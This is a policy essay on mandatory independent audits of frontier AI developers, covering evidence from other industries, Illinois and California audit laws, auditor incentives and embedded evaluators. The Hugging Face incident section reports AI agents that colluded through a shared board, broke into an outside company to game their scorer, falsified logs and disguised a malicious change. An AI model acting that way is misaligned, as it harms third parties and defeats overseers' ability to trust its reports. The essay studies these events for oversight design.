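Heavy vehicles may be different. Elvik (2022) re-analysed an earlier Norwegian study of technical inspections of heavy vehicles and repeated it with more recent data. More inspections were associated with fewer accidents, but other safety measures could have changed at the same time. The finding is still a reason not to conclude from the car studies that vehicle inspections never work.

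The car studies are a reason to judge AI audit schemes by changes in incidents as well as by the number of weaknesses fixed. A regulator might report that developers fixed 90% of the weaknesses their auditors found, but incidents would fall only if those weaknesses had been causing them.

### Certificates and the companies that seek them

Commercial aviation has separate audits for airlines and for the governments that supervise them. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which examines how an airline manages its flights, maintenance, cabin crew, ground handling and cargo, and whether staff follow the written procedures. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits countries through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which checks whether a government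 has adequate aviation laws, qualified inspectors, a sound licensing system and the means to make airlines correct problems. An AI law could need both kinds of audit, since a regulator without enough expertise might approve poor work by auditors.

Airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA (2026). AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a worldwide total of 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights. These figures imply that audited airlines had about 30 accidents and unaudited airlines about 21, although the unaudited airlines made about a fifth of the flights. If the two groups had been equally safe, the unaudited airlines would have had about 11 accidents, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

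Selection is a much more likely explanation. An airline with new aircraft, experienced pilots and a competent national regulator will find the audit easier to pass, and would probably have fewer accidents whether or not it took the audit. IATA's figures show an even wider gap between its members, with 0.72 accidents per million flights, and non-members, with 3.09. Every member able to take the audit is on the registry, but so are some non-members.

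This allows a rough check on the audit's own effect. The published rates imply that members had about 21 of the 30 accidents at audited airlines. The other 9 happened at audited non-members, which made only 1 or 2 million flights, so their accident rate was higher than that of the unaudited airlines. If the audit were the main reason for the members' good record, audited non-members should have had a good record too.

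This calculation suggests that the gap between 0.98 and 2.55 mostly reflects which airlines take the audit. It cannot show that the audit is useless, because it uses rounded figures from a single year and assumes that nearly all members are on the registry. The audited non-members might also have been even worse without the audit. A fairer test would follow airlines before and after their first audit, alongside similar airlines that joined later.

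The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can go wrong when nobody outside the industry checks whether members keep their promises. An American trade association started it in 1989 to improve the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). The programme had no explicit penalties, and supporters hoped that shared codes and pressure from other members would be enough to improve companies' behaviour. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found signs that companies could instead exploit the programme, and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

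Lenox identifies several ways this can happen. In *adverse selection*, a scheme attracts the wrong members, such as heavy polluters who want to share its good name. In *free riding*, companies enjoy the better reputation while others pay for the improvements. An accident at one chemical plant can damage the whole industry's reputation, so a careless member bears only part of the harm from its neglect.

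A simple before-and-after comparison could have made Responsible Care look successful. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The industry replied in the same article that it had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

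King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful industry programmes often use third parties to check their members, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Both points are consistent with the original study of Responsible Care, but it did not test whether adding outside checks and penalties would have made the programme work.

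The evidence on OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard, is more encouraging. Viswanathan and colleagues attributed a 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses to certification. This is striking because the standard only requires companies to adopt certain procedures and doesn't limit the number of injuries.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety after certification, in a sample of 211 manufacturers listed on American stock markets. Sales growth, productivity and profits improved as well. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part spreads quickly to others. That description also fits a developer running thousands of connected AI agents, although the result from factories may not carry over.

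Companies in both studies volunteered for certification, so unmeasured differences between them and other companies may still affect the results. Many of the injury records also come from the employers themselves. *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance*, published by BSI, which sells certification, extends the 20% figure "by inference" to ISO 45001, but the research covered only the standard it replaced, OHSAS 18001.

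### What the successful schemes have in common

The evidence most strongly supports the importance of **consequences**. Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly on all kinds of plants, but pollution fell mainly at those that faced severe penalties. The federal workplace inspections were enforcement visits, whereas Responsible Care had no explicit sanctions. Certification under OHSAS 18001 is a partial exception, since it seems to have helped companies that volunteered for it. Those companies may have wanted to improve anyway, or needed the certificate to win customers. Lawmakers could not rely much on either motive with AI developers that do not want an audit.

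**The audited company does not control the auditor's pay** under the Gujarat reform or in government inspections. OHSAS 18001 is again an exception, because companies normally hire their own certifiers. A company that wants to find its own hazards has less reason to buy a false report than a factory facing closure. An auditor's independence therefore matters most when a bad result would be expensive, as it would be for a developer that cannot release a model until the model passes.

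The evidence for re-checking audits comes from Gujarat alone, where it was one part of a package of reforms. Yet without re-checking, the regulator would have had no good way of knowing how many reports were false. Under the old system, auditors were certified, could serve a plant only for a limited time and risked disqualification, but they still filed many false reports, so a lawmaker cannot tell from an audit firm's qualifications whether its reports are true.

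The evidence for **surprise** is more mixed. Federal inspectors and the hospital inspectors whose visits coincided with fewer deaths both arrived unannounced. But Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both the old and new rules, and pollution still fell under the new ones. Only the back-checks were unannounced. Surprise may therefore be most valuable where people can easily change their behaviour for a day. A developer could assign extra staff to read safety alerts during an audit, but would find it much harder to fabricate six months of convincing alert records overnight.

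Another condition, suggested by the Norwegian car inspections, is that auditors examine things that actually cause harm. AI auditors will have to rely partly on their own judgement about what those things are.

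## Writing an audit requirement for AI developers

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York already made large developers disclose how they manage safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but did not make them hire an outside auditor. The Illinois bill had support from both parties, passing the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

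In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit. Under SB 813 the state will recognise qualified auditors as independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 makes AI auditors register. Nine days later, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadlines forward and asked for advice on stronger rules. The resulting report, which he released on 18 November, recommends that the state require independent testing and verification (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

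### Which developers the duty covers

The Illinois duty applies to "large frontier developers", as defined in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a company first crosses both thresholds, whichever is later.

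The revenue threshold largely answers the objection that audits would burden small companies. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a model as capable as a market leader's without having to be audited. Lawmakers could close this gap by also covering any company that spends more than a set amount on training.

Thresholds based on revenue and computing power do have the advantage that companies cannot easily dispute whether they meet them. The coverage of New York City's Local Law 144 is less clear. The law requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for these summaries on employers' websites and found very few. They could not tell how many employers were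 breaking the law, because an employer has wide discretion to decide that its software is not a covered tool. An employer with an embarrassing result could also conclude that it was safer to publish nothing.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any, probably in part because job applicants rarely know that an algorithm has assessed them. The Comptroller's staff reviewed companies that the agency had already looked at and found many more possible violations than the agency had. Few people outside a frontier developer would know that an audit was missing or inadequate either, so a regulator that relies on complaints may receive few.

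Illinois has a partial remedy. From 2027, every large frontier developer must file an annual disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, a journalist could use the list to check whether each company has published an audit. But a company that never files would not be on the list, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

### Checking promises or judging risk

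An auditor can check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, or judge whether its models are safe enough. Illinois mostly requires the first kind of check. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages risks from using them internally. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations.

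Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if its filter blocks at least 90% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test properly and that the filter blocked 93%. The Illinois auditor does not have to judge whether letting the other 7% through is acceptable.

Checking a developer against its own framework makes the audit more objective, since two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a company ran a test than on whether a model is safe. But it lets the company set its own standard. Illinois also fines developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A promise to "monitor alerts appropriately" is harder to break than a promise that staff will read every alert within 24 hours, but it is also harder to audit. Companies have to publish and justify any material change to the framework within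 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker. A regulator could go further and reject promises too vague for an auditor to test. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how California's frontier law works.

Another gap in the Illinois audit is that it covers only compliance with "this Section", the part of the act about frameworks and transparency reports. The duties to report serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor must therefore examine whether the company follows its own procedure for responding to incidents, but need not check whether it told the state about them. Replacing "this Section" with "this Act" would extend the audit to those duties.

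California's lawmakers considered audits of both kinds. An earlier version of SB 813, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covered checks of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". In the final version, a covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The November recommendations call for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, which moves back towards judging risk. The European Union's code of practice also focuses on the model. Companies that sign it are expected to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

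Timing is another reason to test models as well as audit companies. If an auditor visits each January, a model released in February could be in use for eleven months before the next audit, and the developer may release several more in that time. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as whether managers act on warnings, but tests of a model's abilities are most useful before its release.

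Lawmakers also have to decide which harms an audit requirement should cover. Illinois limits its framework to *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and caused $40 million in damage, the incident would fall well below this threshold. An auditor would still examine the weak controls that allowed the break-in if they also increased the risk of a catastrophe, as they often would. The California report has a similar focus, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the report leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. Some of the report's co-authors reply that having qualified auditors for catastrophic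 risk would make it easier to test for other harms later.

### Which standard the auditor applies

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has such standards, but they do not cover how to check whether an AI agent could escape from its test environment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment as an open technical and policy problem. Designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still notoriously difficult, and experts disagree about the main risks.

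This is a serious objection to requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one to audits in general, because auditors can find faults such as unread safety alerts without any new science. Lawmakers could require auditors to check for these faults now, and add requirements to judge risk as the methods improve.

Someone has to write the standard that auditors apply. The executive order asked the experts to consider having auditors verify developers' safety filings against standards that an independent verification organization had found adequate. In effect, the auditing profession would approve its own standards. This would rely on the people who know the subject best, but if developers choose their auditors, an organization with a lenient standard could attract more clients.

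SB 813 gives more of this work to California's Government Operations Agency. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor that applies for recognition must submit its proposed metrics and methods. The agency must consider existing standards, review its criteria regularly, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The experts' report proposes that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones.

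If the government sets the audit standard, developers have no incentive to shop for a lenient one, but officials may update it too slowly. Because AI models change within months, it would be sensible to put the goals in the statute and the specific tests in regulations that an agency can revise.

A standard also has to specify how thorough an audit must be, because two honest audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, proposes four *AI assurance levels* to show this difference. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI. Higher levels require deeper access and more independent evidence. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to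 deceive them.

The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit might conclude that a company is dangerous, while a brief one might find nothing wrong because the auditor relied on documents that managers had selected. A law could require a modest level for most frontier developers and a higher one for those whose models pose the greatest risks. The highest level would be difficult to require soon because some of the methods it depends on still need research.

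### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813 also lets an independent verification organization accept payment, at market rates, from the company it assesses. Both laws forbid developers from making payment depend on the auditor's findings. This stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year.

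That threat can be worth a lot of money. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one developer. If it writes a mild report, it has a 90% chance of keeping the contract for another year. If it reports a serious problem, the chance falls to 50%. Candour therefore has an expected cost of

$2 million × (0.90 − 0.50) = $0.8 million

Suppose the regulator's back-checks catch one false report in ten. Lying is unprofitable only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the auditor's gain from lying, which here is $0.8 million. So the penalty must be more than $0.8 million ÷ 0.10 = $8 million, or four years of fees from this client.

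Even this may be too low, because an auditor who loses a client also loses the later renewals. If a retained client has a 90% chance of renewing each year, it is worth $2 million ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $20 million in expected fees, ignoring interest. A 40-percentage-point fall in the chance of keeping the client then costs the auditor $8 million, so the penalty must exceed $80 million.

| Chance of catching a false report | Penalty needed if only next year's fee matters | Penalty needed if all future fees matter |
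|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 million | $80 million |
| 25% | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| 50% | $1.6 million | $16 million |

These numbers are invented, and many auditors would tell the truth even against their own interest. But a small audit firm would go bankrupt before it could pay $80 million, so raising the fine beyond what it can pay might not deter it any further.

Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's auditor laws, has also said that evaluators' contracts with AI companies may be a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

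There are several alternatives to a large penalty:

- *Let the regulator assign the auditor.* If the developer has no say in renewal, candour costs the auditor nothing. The California experts recommend that the state consider this, and it was part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.
- *Appoint the auditor for a fixed term, such as four years, without renewal.* The developer must not be able to end the appointment early, and the auditor might still hope for other work from the company afterwards.
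- *Check more reports.* Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by four-fifths.
- *Pay for accuracy.* The Gujarat reform did this in its second year.
- *Remove dishonest auditors from the market.* An auditor with six clients worth $2 million each would lose $12 million a year, far more than it could gain by pleasing one of them.

California's SB 813 requires the state to create procedures for suspending or ending an auditing organization's recognition, and the experts want full licensing. The threat of a ban is weaker if only three firms are qualified, because a regulator may hesitate to ban one of them.

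Assigning auditors is the most direct solution, because it removes the motive to lie and does not depend on catching people afterwards. But it makes the quality of the regulator more important, since an agency that does not understand AI could assign an incompetent auditor and the developer would have to accept it. A developer should therefore be able to object to an auditor for stated reasons, such as work for a direct rival, but not to pick the replacement.

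The state would also need a way to pay the auditors. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its act, so it could collect audit fees the same way. The California experts suggest a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project. A surcharge makes each audit more expensive, so a developer that can choose how much auditing to buy would have a reason to buy less.

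### What independence means

An auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still depend on it for income. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having "a financial interest in the other party", but the act does not define the phrase. It seems clear that the phrase covers shares, but less clear whether it covers an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer, since the act expressly lets the developer pay for the audit. A drafter could settle this by capping the percentage of revenue an auditor may earn from a single client.

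AB 1405 has more detailed rules. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that registered auditors may not check their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the previous 12 months. For example, an engineer who leaves a company in March cannot audit the monitoring system she ran there until the following March.

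The legislature weakened the bill's rules on auditors taking jobs with a developer after auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions would have barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there while the audit is in progress, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Since AI companies can pay far more than most auditors earn, some auditors may avoid offending a potential employer.

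But strict rules also reduce the already small number of qualified auditors. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked at a frontier developer, and banning them all could leave nobody competent to do the audits. A wider objection is that there are too few auditors for any mandate. One exception in the European code applies when a company has searched for a qualified independent evaluator and could not find one. This is practical, but a company that gains from not finding anyone may not search very hard. A better exception would require the regulator to confirm that nobody suitable was available.

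The shortage also comes partly from low demand. Few firms will train AI auditors until companies have to hire them, so it helps to leave time between a law's passage and its first audits. Illinois allows about a year and a half. It also accepts audit firms that hire outside technical experts, so an accounting firm could provide experience with records and interviews while AI researchers provide technical expertise. Only a handful of developers would need audits at first, so a few such teams might be enough.

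California's auditor registry could make it harder for small audit firms to enter the market. Under AB 1405, anyone selling or conducting a covered audit from January 2029 must register and pay an annual fee. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay an average of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. University groups and non-profits could more easily afford a fee based on an auditor's revenue.

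The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules. Newsom's order brings forward the deadlines for setting up the registry, to December 2027, and for SB 813's criteria, to May 2027.

### Who reads the report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Where those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

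Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report that explains how to get past a filter would help criminals. But in Illinois the company also sends the redacted copy to the state, which weakens the requirement. The Attorney General and the emergency management agency can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to have some, but the act does not clearly entitle officials to demand them.

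If a developer can redact the audit report before the state sees it, it could remove a damaging passage, call it a trade secret, and leave the state unable to check the claim. A clearer rule would give the complete report to a small number of officials with suitable security and let the company propose redactions only for the public copy. The auditor should send the report directly to the state. Under the Illinois procedure, it goes to the developer first, which gives the company a chance to press for changes while it can still call the report a draft.

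California's laws make even less public. An auditor registered under AB 1405 gives its report to the client. Independent verification organizations must send the state and legislature an annual report covering their methods, funding and governance, but not what they found at each company. This would help the state compare auditors but not identify unsafe developers.

Illinois gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but they also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. For example, to verify a finding that staff missed only two alerts, the second auditor would need to see the same records. The developer has to keep the unredacted report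 for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the audit provisions do not require it to keep the evidence behind the report. A drafter could add that duty and still let the developer keep all sensitive files on its premises.

### What follows a bad finding

Under the Illinois act, an auditor who finds a problem must describe it and include any recommendations. The act sets no deadline for repairs and does not require the developer to follow the recommendations. If the problem means the developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties. Members of the public cannot sue under the act.

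These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the law to apply, earns about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. Most frontier developers earn far more. A company that expects to gain $20 million by releasing a model a week early might treat the fine as a business expense. Bad publicity could cost it more, but only if the redactions leave enough information for people to notice the violation.

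Maximum fines under the European Union's AI Act rise with a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model, demand information and order a company to reduce serious risks. A regulator with these powers does not have to rely entirely on an auditor the company hired.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that disregarded it would break a public promise but face no statutory penalty. The accord may still make outside assessment more normal and give auditors experience before any legal duty begins. But it is a weak substitute for a law, because the company with the worst results has the most to gain from dropping out.

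The California experts propose letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the order that commissioned the experts' report suggested that independent verification organizations could keep checking this. The power matters when a model is already causing harm, but a shutdown would be too drastic a response to most audit findings. If an auditor finds that staff missed 12 days of alerts, that is a real fault, but no sensible official would close a service with millions of users over it.

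Most findings need a milder response. A law could give the developer 30 days to repair a serious fault or explain the delay, have the auditor check the repair, and impose daily fines scaled to the developer's revenue if the fault remains. For the most dangerous faults, it could bar the developer from releasing new models until the auditor confirms the repair. Graduated penalties would also give companies with lesser faults a reason to repair them, which Gujarat's penalties largely failed to do.

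Some companies may want an audit mainly to protect themselves in court. As introduced in early 2025, SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private certifier had approved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Someone injured by a certified model might then have had no claim, even if the certifier had missed an obvious danger. Developers would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

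The final law removes the immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show a jury that it had an audit, and the injured person can reply that the audit was superficial or that the company ignored its findings. This still helps careful companies, and it may be the main reason for a developer to volunteer for what the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls a "voluntary flexible framework". A jury might still trust a clean report too much. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting a developer rely on an audit in court only if it discloses the full report to the other side.

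### State audits and federal law

Congress could make much of this irrelevant, because a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Newsom's order describes federal action as "not forthcoming", and CalMatters reported in November that he saw the state as filling a gap left by the lack of federal AI rules. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could change that if Congress passed it. Its effect on the states would depend heavily on whether it set minimum requirements or barred states from adding their own.

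Illinois has prepared for a federal law that does not fully override state law. A developer can comply with the state act by following federal rules that Illinois has designated as equivalent. To qualify, those rules must require independent audits at least substantially as strict as the state's. A developer that takes this option and breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois act. The arrangement spares companies from paying for two nearly identical audits, and other states could recognise each other's audits in the same way. SB 813 similarly directs California's agency to accept existing reports and audits where practicable.

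None of this would protect the Illinois audit requirement if Congress expressly banned such laws. Illinois could not consistently object to pre-emption in principle, because its own act prevents the state's cities from regulating frontier models. A state worried about pre-emption could put its rules for auditors in a separate statute from its duties for developers, as California did. A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI developers might leave the auditor registry in force, although a broadly worded ban could override both statutes.

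## Giving outside evaluators access inside AI companies

What an outside evaluator can learn about an AI developer depends on which systems it sees, which employees it talks to, how long it stays and what it may publish. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let several outside groups work inside their offices, on very different terms. Lawmakers can therefore compare what evaluators could establish under each set of terms.

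Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to evaluate models inside AI companies itself, but the most serious incident of the summer supports it.

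### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to message each other through a shared internal system. Around 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.

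OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

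The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, including the agents' reasoning, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but could not determine whether the company had been careless.

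The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. The transcripts included each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

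For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one covering agents that had used the message board. They then took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

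This worked much like the back-checks in Gujarat, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not reveal anything missing from both.

Time was scarcer. Many transcripts ran to several million *tokens*, the fragments of text that models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read about 3.6 million tokens, or roughly one such transcript.

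The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one attacker gave a malicious change an innocent description, the AI analyst did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

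Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their AI analysts had lied, but they thought the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without the analysts' help. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives, which depends more on the AI summaries.

The longer stay clearly helped. Until the third visit, the investigators had mistaken a leading agent's name for the name of a project phase. By the end, they could show that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also found that agents had worked hard to falsify records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, though all the ones the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests.

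Falsified transcripts are a new problem for auditors because an AI developer could unknowingly hand over logs that its own agents have altered. Gujarat's regulator also had to worry about false pollution readings, but the concern there was that people would invent them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators were allowed to say where removals mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own account on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators did not see that account beforehand, and their task did not include checking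 it.

METR took no payment for this work, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their main conclusions. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it needs an invitation.

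According to The Decoder, METR also says that investigators looking more deeply into the causes of such incidents should be able to search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also run experiments that leave out parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### The September pledges

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. He suggested METR for the role. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported giving evaluators "employee-like access", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

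An employee can usually investigate a question without asking permission at each step. If a safety researcher finds a strange gap in a monitoring record, she can message the engineer who runs the monitor, read the discussion from that week and then look at the code. An outside evaluator who needs permission for each of these steps may never reach the code, and the company learns from her requests what she is looking for.

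The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* reports that one of OpenAI's seven principles for assessors was that companies should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that a criminal could use, provided the company cannot keep extending it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

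### What each company agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights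 but much deeper access.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo Research is described in the most detail. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitoring would catch it.

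The table compares these terms with Anthropic's. Its information on METR comes from CNA. Its information on Apollo comes from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what internal risk assessment teams see | Code, data, records and models relevant to agreed claims and periods |
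| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can question publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; Apollo can explain how this affects them |
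| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports with independent conclusions, but restrictions on using what staff say |

The restriction on what staff say is unusual. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap itself, or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation*. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's claim. The rule keeps rumours out of a report, since the engineer may be wrong, but it also lets a company suppress a true claim that has left no written record.

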